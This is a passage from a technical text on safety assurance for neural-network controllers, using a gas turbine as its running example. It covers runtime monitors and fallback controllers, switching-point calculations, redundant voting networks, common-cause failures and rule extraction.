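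A common remedy for false alarms is to wait for three alarms in a row. Readings taken 0.1 s apart are nearly identical, so one false alarm will probably be followed by others. Runs of three false alarms will therefore probably be more common than if false alarms were independent, when only about 8 inputs in a million would complete one. Waiting also delays the response by 0.2 s. After a loss of load at 0.7 kg/s, the shaft gains 5% of rated speed per second, so it gains 1% during the delay, when only 3% separates 102% from overspeed.

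### Grounds for relying on a detector

Operators notice a detector's false alarms at once, because the turbine stops or a light comes on, but a missed fault looks like normal running, as does a detector that has stopped working. Engineers therefore need to test the detector in service, for example by adding 7.2 to one neuron's result in a copy of the calculation once a day and checking that the alarm goes off. They also need to keep records that let them count missed faults later.

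To justify relying on a detector, its makers need to measure its rates of misses and false alarms for each kind of fault it covers, with faults occurring as often as expected in service. They must show that it responds before the hazard develops and that the fault it should detect cannot also disable it. Some methods must meet further conditions.

| Detector | Further conditions for relying on it | Signs of failure in operation |
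|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check | The sensors do not share a cause of failure, and the tolerances also fit rapid changes | Alarms at every change of load; no sign if all the sensors drift together |
| Distance score | Tests on this network link high scores to wrong outputs | More alarms after maintenance or a change of season; bad commands with low scores |
| Checksum | The stored sums match the current weights, and the threshold comes from measured rounding | Constant alarms after retraining if nobody updates the sums; no sign of small errors |
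| Supervising network | Engineers repeat the injection tests whenever the main network changes | Missed test faults after an update |
| Uncertainty threshold | High uncertainty goes with large errors in tests | Confident commands that the records later show to be wrong |
| Conformal warning | The calibration cases are exchangeable with current operation | More dangerous situations without a warning than the guarantee allows |

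## Monitoring the system and switching to a conventional controller

A fault detector can raise an alarm, but that alone doesn't keep the turbine safe. One solution is to pair the neural network with a conventional controller as a fallback. The network sets the fuel flow in normal operation while a small monitor reads the shaft speed. If the speed gets too close to 105%, the monitor disconnects the network and the fallback sets the flow instead. Engineers still have to assure the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but these are ordinary software with a written specification.

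### From the safety bag to ASTM F3269

This arrangement is one kind of safety bag. Winther and Fredriksen note that a safety bag can check either the network's commands or their effect on the machine. Checking the commands limits the network to those the monitor's designers thought reasonable, so the monitor may reject a fuel command better than any they had considered. Checking the effect, in this case the shaft speed, lets the network act freely until intervention is necessary, but it works only if the speed changes slowly enough for the fallback to correct it.

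The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items. They then check that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the combination always sorts correctly.

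A fuel command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha proposes predicting the state that the command would lead to. The system carries out the command if the simple controller could keep the machine stable in that state, and otherwise rejects it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

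The aviation industry calls this approach runtime assurance. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 sets out how to apply it to aircraft, and Winther and Fredriksen describe the standard as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which monitors with trusted inputs observe the complex function, and a switch passes control to an alternative function when the monitors detect a threat to safety. Developers must assure the monitors, the switch and the alternative to a higher level than the complex function. If the whole system needs level A, the strictest of aviation's five levels, current practice lets the complex function drop to level C but no lower. A neural network used as the complex function therefore still needs some assurance of its own, and Fenn and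 colleagues note that there is no agreed way to demonstrate it.

The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to show that a system that monitors and overrides the main controller needs no information about how that controller works.

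### Three claims the design must support

Without a separate overspeed trip, the monitor and the fallback are all that protects the turbine from a bad fuel command. Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that developers must support in this situation. For the turbine, they are:

1. The monitor detects the approach to overspeed and hands over control in time.
2. The fallback can keep the shaft below 105% from the state in which it receives the turbine.
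3. Neither the network nor the monitor can prevent the fallback from doing so.

A conventional controller that has run the turbine well for years may still fail as a fallback. In normal service it has mostly kept the speed near 100%, but as a fallback it takes over only when the speed is high and rising, so engineers have to test it from those states. After a long wait, its first command may also be far from what the turbine needs. Many conventional controllers add up the speed error over time to correct small, lasting deviations, and this total can grow too large if the fallback keeps adding while the network is in control. Engineers prevent this by continually resetting the total to match the actual fuel flow.

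To show that nothing can disable the fallback, engineers have to look for everything it shares with the network. If both run on one processor, a network calculation that takes too long could delay the fallback. Sha therefore requires proof that the simple component always runs on time and that faults in the complex one cannot corrupt it. The two controllers also share the fuel valve, and if it sticks open, neither can reduce the flow.

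If the claims hold, the amount of testing falls dramatically. Suppose the network drives the turbine to the switching point at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail in at most 1 of 5,000 handovers. The dangerous failure rate is then

10⁻³ × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is within the limit for SIL 2. By the same formula as for failure-free hours, the engineers need about 3,000 hours of operation without a handover and 15,000 successful handovers in a simulator. Testing the network alone to the same rate would take 15 million hours. However, the simulated handovers must resemble the real ones. If the network tends to fail in exactly the situations that the fallback handles worst, the multiplication gives too low a rate.

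### Calculating the switching point

Suppose part of the load disconnects, and the network keeps the fuel flow 0.2 kg/s higher than the turbine now needs. The shaft speed rises by 2% of rated speed per second. The monitor takes 0.1 s to detect this and switch to the fallback, which takes another 0.8 s to stop the rise. The speed sensor may also read 0.3% too low.

During the 0.9 s before the rise stops, the speed increases by at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8%. The true speed at the start must therefore be no higher than 105 − 1.8 = 103.2%. Since the sensor may be showing 0.3% less than that, control must pass at a reading of 102.9%. In general, with a rate of rise r, monitoring time t_m, fallback time t_f and sensor error e, the switching point is

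s_switch = 105 − r · (t_m + t_f) − e

The calculation is slightly conservative because it assumes the speed keeps rising at the full 2% per second until the fallback stops it. In practice, the rise slows as the valve closes.

This margin does not help much if the engineers have underestimated how fast the speed can rise. When the turbine loses its whole load at a flow of 0.7 kg/s, the speed rises by 5% per second. The table shows what happens if the monitor still switches at 102.9%, and the speed at which it should have switched.

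| Rate of rise (% per second) | Highest speed after switching at 102.9% | Switching point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.1% | 103.8% |
| 2 | 105.0% | 102.9% |
| 3 | 105.9% | 102.0% |
| 5 | 107.7% | 100.2% |

After a complete loss of load, the shaft would reach 105.7% even if the rise in speed slowed steadily to zero over the fallback's 0.8 s. A fixed switching point of 100.2% would prevent this, but the turbine passes that speed whenever the grid runs slightly fast, so the fallback would be in control much of the time.

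Hobbs and colleagues explain the underlying problem by separating allowed states from safe ones. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but it can no longer stop in time. Similarly, a shaft at 103% is below the limit, but if its speed is rising by 5% per second, the fallback can't save it. The monitor therefore has to consider the rate of rise as well as the speed, and switch when

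reading + 0.3 + 0.9 · r ≥ 105

At a steady 102%, the left side is 102.3, so the network stays in control. After a complete loss of load, the monitor switches at 100.2%.

This rule depends on measuring the rate accurately. If each reading has a random error of up to 0.05%, a rate calculated from two readings 0.1 s apart can be wrong by 1% per second, which shifts the prediction by 0.9%. Averaging over more readings reduces the noise but delays the response. The engineers could also give the monitor a signal from the generator's circuit breaker, so that it switches to the conventional controller as soon as the load disconnects.

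For more complicated machines, a single formula may not describe the safe states. The monitor can instead repeatedly simulate how the fallback would respond from the current state, and switch to it when the simulation comes too close to the limit. Auto GCAS works this way, comparing its projected recovery path with a map of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

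### Repeated switching

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it does so as soon as the reading drops below 102.9%, the network may immediately command too much fuel again. The valve then swings between two flows. This effect, called chatter, wears out machinery.

A common remedy is hysteresis, where the threshold for returning control to the network is lower than the threshold for the handover. If control returned at 101%, the fallback would hold it for longer. But if the network's command is still 0.2 kg/s too high, the shaft is back at 102.9% in about a second. Hysteresis therefore works poorly when the network will repeat its mistake, although it works well when the cause was a brief disturbance.

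A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a reset by an operator who has investigated the cause. Auto GCAS latches temporarily, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. For the turbine, a reasonable compromise would be to allow one automatic return and require an operator's reset after a second handover within the hour.

Engineers can avoid abrupt switching with a filter that changes each command as little as safety requires. As the turbine approached its limit, the filter would gradually reduce the network's 0.7 kg/s to the highest flow from which recovery was still possible. Hobbs and colleagues say that the filter removes chatter but makes the system more complex and usually requires more computing power.

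### Over-cautious monitors

Users may turn off a monitor that intervenes too often, which leaves them unprotected. While Auto GCAS was in development, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers ordered their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions", which puts the system's purpose last.

They also needed a measure of what counted as interference. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the researchers set the limit at 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so Auto GCAS is not a nuisance if it acts later than that.

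The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with an elevator, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because an unnecessary delay does little harm. An unnecessary handover at the turbine mainly reduces efficiency, provided the fallback can continue to generate electricity. Fenn and colleagues note that how good the fallback has to be also depends on how often handovers are expected. A controller that can only keep the turbine idling may be enough if a handover happens once a year, but not if it happens every day.

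### Machines without a safe state

Many fallbacks rely on a state the machine can safely stay in. A railway signalling system sets its signals to stop, and a nuclear reactor shuts down. The turbine can also shut down, but a hospital that depends on its electricity would then need another supply.

Because an aircraft cannot stop in the air, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the fallback can bring it into a repeating path, such as a circle at a safe height. Similarly, they suggest that a spacecraft can move to an orbit that avoids collisions. Circling does not end the emergency, because the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel, but it gives a person or another system time to find a landing place.

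Standing still may be dangerous even for a vehicle that can stop. The driverless shuttle in Las Vegas had stopped when the truck backed into it. Developers therefore have to show that stopping is safe wherever and whenever the fallback might stop the vehicle.

### Safe use of AI or safe AI

Winther and Fredriksen base their case for "safe use of AI" on this kind of architecture. In their view, making the AI itself safe limits what it can do, because developers must restrict it to methods they can assure, control what it learns or reject its unusual outputs. They would first look for a system design that reduces the need to trust the AI. A network could then keep learning in service, because the arguments for the monitor and the fallback do not depend on the network's weights.

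Winther and Fredriksen compare two ways of upgrading an existing controller. If the turbine has an independent overspeed trip, the trip provides safety, and the old controller can serve as a fallback that provides reliability by preventing most of the shutdowns a bad network would cause. Without the trip, the monitor and fallback have to provide both safety and reliability. Winther and Fredriksen prefer the design with the trip, but consider the one without it viable if the machine changes slowly enough.

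I find this convincing for the turbine, where the hazard is a single measurable quantity and a trip is standard equipment. It is less convincing for one of their other examples, a car that stays in its lane by following a cable buried in the road. The software would need only a few lines of code, but installing the cable would mean digging up the roads. They accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option and give autonomous driving as an example.

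Camera perception is difficult to monitor because the monitor may need to solve the same problem as the network. A speed monitor compares a measurement with a limit, but a monitor for a pedestrian detector would have to determine whether there is a pedestrian in the image. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. For example, a rule that requires two arms, two legs and a standing posture excludes a person in a wheelchair.

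Fenn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the assurance requirements. At the strictest level, the monitors must detect every failure of the network under all operating conditions, and it is unclear whether they can. Many detectors that monitor the network's inputs are themselves trained on data, so they need the same kind of assurance as the network.

Developers can sometimes replace a difficult question with an easier one. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a conventional program could detect objects of any kind to avoid collisions, while the network identifies which are pedestrians. They also propose treating any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian whenever the network's confidence is low. This would be very cautious, and it would not help when the network misclassifies an object with high confidence.

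### Monitors that use the network's outputs

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to make such object detectors less cautious. They build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program looks for obstacles in laser scanner measurements. The program is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the scanner and the program's settings. Engineers can use this to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for a car parked in the next lane.

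Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the neural network's lane detection, so the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles beyond that. Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified information such as this lane detection. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the information comes from a function independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither function feeds into the other, directly or through other functions.

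If the monitor instead uses a result that the obstacle detector also depends on, one fault can cause errors in both, and the guarantee no longer holds. The turbine's monitor would have this problem if it read the shaft speed from the output of the network's noise filter. Bansal and colleagues also exclude results that depend on the obstacle detector's output, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

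The design was tested in a driving simulator by making the network miss a stationary obstacle. Each combination of design and obstacle position was tested ten times.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
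| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both monitored designs stopped and the run ended there. In a separate simulator, the monitor could also alert the network's route planner to the missed obstacle, and the planner then found a way past it in 29 of 39 runs.

The improvement from one completed route to seven is large, but the tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic. The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors and covers only failures of obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the risk is higher than with Perception Simplex if lane detection fails as well. For example, a wrong lane boundary could make the monitor treat an obstacle straight ahead as if it were in the next lane. Their definition of independence also allows the two functions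 to share a camera, so one dirty lens could affect both.

### Proving that a monitor is correct

Since the whole design relies on the monitor, its code should be backed by stronger evidence than testing. NASA uses the language Copilot to write monitors, which a compiler translates into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks each translation by proving that the Copilot specification and the C program start in matching states and that every step preserves the match. The C program therefore raises the same alarms as the specification, at the same steps, for any sequence of inputs.

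The tool found several bugs in the compiler. One bug made the function that gives the sign of a number return 1 for zero instead of 0. A turbine monitor that applied this function to the speed's rate of change would have treated a constant speed as a rising one. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown drones with monitors checked by the tool. The monitors warned of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

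The proof still relies on the Clang compiler, which Scott and colleagues trust to turn the C code into machine instructions correctly. They check the code with Clang's optimisations turned off. By default, the tool does not analyse decimal arithmetic in detail and shows only that both programs perform the same operations in the same order.

In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) avoids the translation to C by writing a monitor directly in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The monitor protects people who work beside a robot. It rates the situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency, and responds by letting the robot continue, slowing it down or ordering one of two kinds of stop. Rashid proves that the robot continues at normal speed only if the rating is safe, and that the monitor always chooses the mildest response its policy permits. The monitor gave the expected response in seven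 example situations, but Rashid has not yet connected it to a physical robot.

These proofs hold for any thresholds, including bad ones. If an engineer accidentally swapped the robot's warning and stopping distances, every theorem would still be true. The turbine's switching point of 102.9% depends on the valve stopping the rise in 0.8 s. After years of service, the valve might stick and need 1.2 s. The monitor would still switch at 102.9%, as proved, but the shaft would reach 105.8%.

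## Running redundant networks and voting on their outputs

Redundancy works earlier than a monitor, which intervenes only once the shaft speed is heading for the limit. Several channels, each a computer with its software and sometimes its own sensors, compute the fuel flow in parallel, and a voter combines their results into a single command sent to the valve. Voting among three channels is an old arrangement in hardware, and Forsberg and colleagues list it as a traditional but expensive protection against bit flips in neural networks.

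### What identical copies mask

Suppose three computers run the turbine network with the same 81 weights. A particle changes a weight in one of them, and that computer commands 3.7 kg/s while the other two command 0.60 kg/s. The voter passes on 0.60 kg/s, and the turbine is undisturbed. After a loss of load, however, all three command 0.70 kg/s because they compute the same learned function, and the voter passes on that value too.

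A common-cause failure occurs when several channels fail at once for the same reason. Identical copies of a neural network share every learned mistake, so each mistake is a common-cause failure. Redundant hardware can fail this way too. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

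Redundant networks can mask one another's learned mistakes only if they have learned different things. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) recommend using three or more components. They distinguish functional diversity, in which each component uses different kinds of input, from design diversity, in which the components have different models, training data and development teams.

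At the turbine, a network that reads the generator's electrical output could detect a loss of load that speed and temperature do not reveal. But if only one of the three networks has that input, the commands after a loss of load are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.20 kg/s. The vote then rejects 0.20 kg/s, the only correct command, so at least two networks need the extra measurement.

### Voting on classes and numbers

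In classification, the voter outputs the label that more than half of the channels chose. A weighted vote gives some channels more influence. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes weights that depend on each model's confidence and reliability, and proposes using failure mode and effects analysis to determine how dangerous each recognition error would be.

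Fuel commands rarely agree exactly, because each computer reads its sensors at a slightly different moment. The voter therefore takes the median, the middle value when the commands are in order. For 0.60, 0.61 and 3.7 kg/s, the median is 0.61 kg/s. The average would be 1.64 kg/s, which the output clamp would turn into full fuel.

If two of three commands are within tolerance, so is the median, because it is either one of those two or lies between them. The median is out of tolerance only when two channels err in the same direction. With commands of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.72, for example, the median is 0.60 even if the first is too low and the last too high.

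### Matching objects before the vote

Voting is harder when each network outputs a list of objects with bounding boxes, because the voter must first match the boxes that refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, describe a procedure that pools all the boxes and groups those that have the same class and an overlap of at least 0.5, measured as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

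Suppose two detectors each draw a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high around a pedestrian. If one box is 20 pixels to the side of the other, they share 16,000 of the 24,000 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.67, and the voter counts them as one object. At 40 pixels the overlap is 0.43, and the voter treats them as two objects with one vote each. A rule that requires two votes out of three then discards both, although both detectors found the pedestrian.

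Once the boxes are grouped, the voter can keep every group (affirmative), only those found by at least half of the detectors (consensus), or only those found by all of them (unanimous). The choice depends on which error is more dangerous. Forsberg and colleagues point out that an aircraft looking for a runway must not mistake a motorway for one, but that close to the ground it must not miss an obstacle. A unanimous vote would therefore suit runway detection, while an affirmative vote would suit obstacle detection.

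Voting does not always beat the best single network. In a driving simulator, Nagao and Machida scored detectors on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. Three different detectors combined by consensus vote scored 0.560, while the best of the three scored 0.588 alone. Adding a fourth detector raised the combined score to 0.609, and adding a fifth lowered it to 0.559.

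### Ties, failed channels and the voter

With two channels, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong, so the system needs a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe two examples. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for a set time, the slat and flap system disconnected. The aircraft could still fly and land without it. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and switched the signals to red when the results differed.

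If one of the turbine's three channels has failed and the other two command 0.60 and 0.75 kg/s, the voter could take the lower flow. This protects the shaft from overspeed but may reduce the electricity generated. The voter could instead hand over to a conventional fallback controller.

A failed channel must not hold up or disturb the rest. The voter needs a time limit for each result, and Morikawa and Matsubara want every channel to detect its own faults and stop its output. Forsberg and colleagues add that the system has to detect and restart failed copies if bit flips may occur often. Suppose a fault corrupts each computer once in 10,000 hours, and a restart with fresh weights takes one minute. The rate at which a second computer fails while the first is still faulty is

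3 × 10⁻⁴ × 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 1/60 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

If nobody checks the three computers until an inspection after 1,000 hours, the chance that at least two have failed by then is about 2.5%. That averages 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. If one fault in a hundred affects all three together, such faults alone cause 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, however quickly the computers restart.

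Errors in the voter go straight to the valve, so the voter needs at least the integrity level of the function it serves. If the voter fails dangerously once in a million hours, the system cannot do better than that, however many channels it has. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests making the voter a separate software module, which also makes it easier to review.

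A median voter can fail when one channel outputs "not a number" (NaN), so it has to remove such values before voting. A common formula for the median of a, b and c is max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c)). Suppose the code for max and min returns the second value whenever its comparison is false. If a is 0.60, b is 0.61 and c is NaN, the voter outputs NaN even though two channels are healthy.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

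Let each of three channels be wrong with probability p = 0.01, independently of the others. A two-out-of-three vote is wrong if at least two channels are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

Voting has made errors about 34 times rarer. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's errors are common to all three. The common errors have a probability of 0.001, and no vote can remove them. Each channel's own errors have a probability of 0.009, so the total is approximately

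0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012

This is four times as high as with independent errors. The table shows how the result depends on the common share. Adding two more channels helps little once that share is substantial.

| Share of errors common to all channels | Three channels wrong | Five channels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| 50% | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |

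In these figures, any two simultaneous errors count as a failure. In practice, a three-way vote returns a wrong label if two channels choose the same wrong label, but if they choose different ones, there is no majority and the system can respond safely.

### Independently written programs that failed together

The idea that separately developed systems fail independently was applied to conventional software before it was applied to neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter combines the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s with 27 students at two universities, who worked without discussing the task. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of one million tests.

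Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed at once on two tests. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student overlooked one of these cases. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence can overstate the method's reliability, not that the method is useless.

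Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

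Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. The worst group of three failed 419 times, so voting protected well against an unusually bad program but much less against mistakes the programs shared.

### Why hard inputs make versions fail together

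Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their developers share nothing but the task. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the versions that developers might produce that would fail on input x. A hard input has a high θ. If p is the average of θ over the inputs that occur in service, a randomly chosen version fails with probability p. The probability that two independently chosen versions both fail is the average of θ²:

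P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The same reasoning applies to networks if θ(x) is the proportion of possible training runs that produce a network that is wrong on x.

In each row of the next table, a single network is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the networks fail only on hard inputs. The rows differ only in how the errors are spread over the inputs.

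| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a network fails on a hard input | Vote of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.0003 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.0052 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.0100 |
| 1.25% | 80% | 0.0112 |

Voting does not reduce the error rate in the third row. In the last row it raises the error rate, because most networks are wrong on the hard inputs and outvote those that are right. Adding channels would raise it further.

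Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, in which no input causes more than 10% of the versions to fail and a single version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but with their distribution of difficulty it takes 17. They assumed a perfect voter, and because they had no measurements of θ, they chose a distribution that seemed reasonable.

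Testing can make the remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. If engineers add the same 500 records of load loss to the training data of all three turbine networks, each network may improve, but all three may share the mistakes that those records do not correct.

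### How far separately trained networks share errors

*Combining diverse neural nets* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 1997) compared several ways of making networks differ. The networks used simulated data from a ship's diesel engine to classify its fuel injection as early, late or correct. The study measured the correlation between the networks' failures, where 1 means that two networks fail on the same inputs and 0 means that one network's failure does not help predict the other's.

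| Difference between the networks | Correlation of failures |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Separate training sets of pressure data | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| Pressure, temperature or both as input | Three quarters within 0.05 of zero, the highest 0.77 |

Changing the starting weights had hardly any effect because the networks learned almost the same function from the same data. Training the networks on data from different sensors worked best. When only one sensor is available, Sharkey and Sharkey suggest transforming its data in different ways before training.

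They then selected three networks with different inputs that never failed together on a set of 314 test cases. A majority vote got all of these right, and all 100 cases in a second set. The first score follows from how the networks were selected, and the second set is small. A single network that is wrong in 1.7% of cases, about the average for those trained on pressure data, would make no errors on 100 cases 18% of the time. The correlations are therefore stronger evidence for using different sensors than the perfect scores are.

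Nagao and Machida found a similar effect of architecture in their detectors. Two closely related detectors from the YOLO family made the same errors on an average of about 16% of the objects in an image, counting false detections, compared with about 7% for two detectors with different architectures, FCOS and SSD. Using one detector with five cameras also reduced the common errors, but the combined score fell with every voting method, partly because the outer cameras did not see everything the central one did.

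Most of the other recent measurements concern language models. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five of them on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between models in which problems they got right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

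Buying models from different companies may not stop them from making the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found little diversity to exploit across 20 providers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base models. It also cites a finding that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. These results do not give a figure for three small turbine networks, but the problem of shared training data also applies to them if all three learn from the same plant records.

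### Testing a claim of diversity

In an ensemble, a voter combines the outputs of several networks. This can lower the error rate, but it does not explain the behaviour of any individual network. Voting therefore does not supply the analysis of neurons and weights that Kurd and Kelly require as evidence of correct function.

The objection is sound as far as correct function is concerned. But measured diversity is evidence of how often failures coincide, and it can support a claim about the failure rate of the whole system. Engineers make such claims about hardware without explaining why each component fails. However, they have long records of hardware failure rates, whereas Fenn and colleagues find no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components. The claim about the whole system therefore depends heavily on the tests.

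A reviewer can begin by listing everything the channels share, such as sensors, training records, the people who labelled those records, software libraries and the specification. Each item is a possible common cause of failure, and the developers should either remove it or show that its failure is harmless.

The next step is to count joint failures on test cases that were not used to train or select the networks. Suppose the reviewer tests the three turbine channels in 10,000 separate situations, and each is wrong in 100 of them. If their failures were independent, two or more channels would fail together in about three situations. If the reviewer finds 12, the claim of independence is no longer credible, because independent channels would produce that many joint failures in fewer than one in 10,000 repeats of the whole test. The estimated failure rate of the vote is then 0.0012 per situation,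 and the safety case should use that figure instead of 0.0003. The situations must be separate, because readings taken 0.1 s apart would count one mistake many times.

Summary measures can hide the problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the share of the gain expected under independence that voting delivers. For the channels above, it is

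(0.01 − 0.0012) / (0.01 − 0.0003) ≈ 90%

which sounds excellent although the vote fails four times as often as independence predicts. Correlation can mislead as well. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that a lower correlation does not necessarily mean fewer shared errors. Two networks that are each wrong 1% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, fail together on about 0.5% of inputs. Two that are wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of only 0.1, do so on 1.9%. The reviewer should ask for the number of joint failures itself.

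An overall count can also miss rare hazards, so the reviewer should test situations such as loss of load, start-up and sensor failure separately. If all three channels make the same mistake, neither the vote nor the spread of their answers, which engineers sometimes use to estimate uncertainty, will reveal it. The test therefore needs a correct answer from another source, such as a simulator that includes the generator.

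Developers have to repeat the measurements whenever they retrain a channel, because the new network may share errors that the old one did not. Showing that all three channels fail together less than once in a billion hours also takes as much failure-free operation as showing the same for a single network. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the arguments for assuming it without experimental support are not strong enough either.

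## Extracting rules from a trained network

Rule extraction derives readable if-then rules that reproduce or approximate a network's behaviour, so unlike voting, it addresses the function the network has learned. A reviewer can check the rules against the turbine's requirements, search them for conditions that lead to a hazard, and compare the rules from before and after retraining. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers and concluded that industry has a crucial need for networks that are easier to interpret.

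### Kinds of extraction and measures of quality

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) introduced the usual classification of rule-extraction methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Decompositional methods read rules from the weights, usually neuron by neuron, and combine them into rules for the whole network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs for many inputs. Eclectic methods combine the two, for example by using the weights to decide which inputs to try. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) add in *The truth will come to light* that most work until then had focused on feedforward networks, in which information flows in one direction.

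Since Kurd and Kelly do not accept black-box evidence of correct function, they favour decompositional methods over pedagogical ones.

*Understanding the data*, an online summary of the field, lists four measures of rule quality:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct answer.
- Fidelity is the share on which they give the same answer as the network.
- Consistency is high if the rules extracted after separate training runs give the same answers on new inputs.
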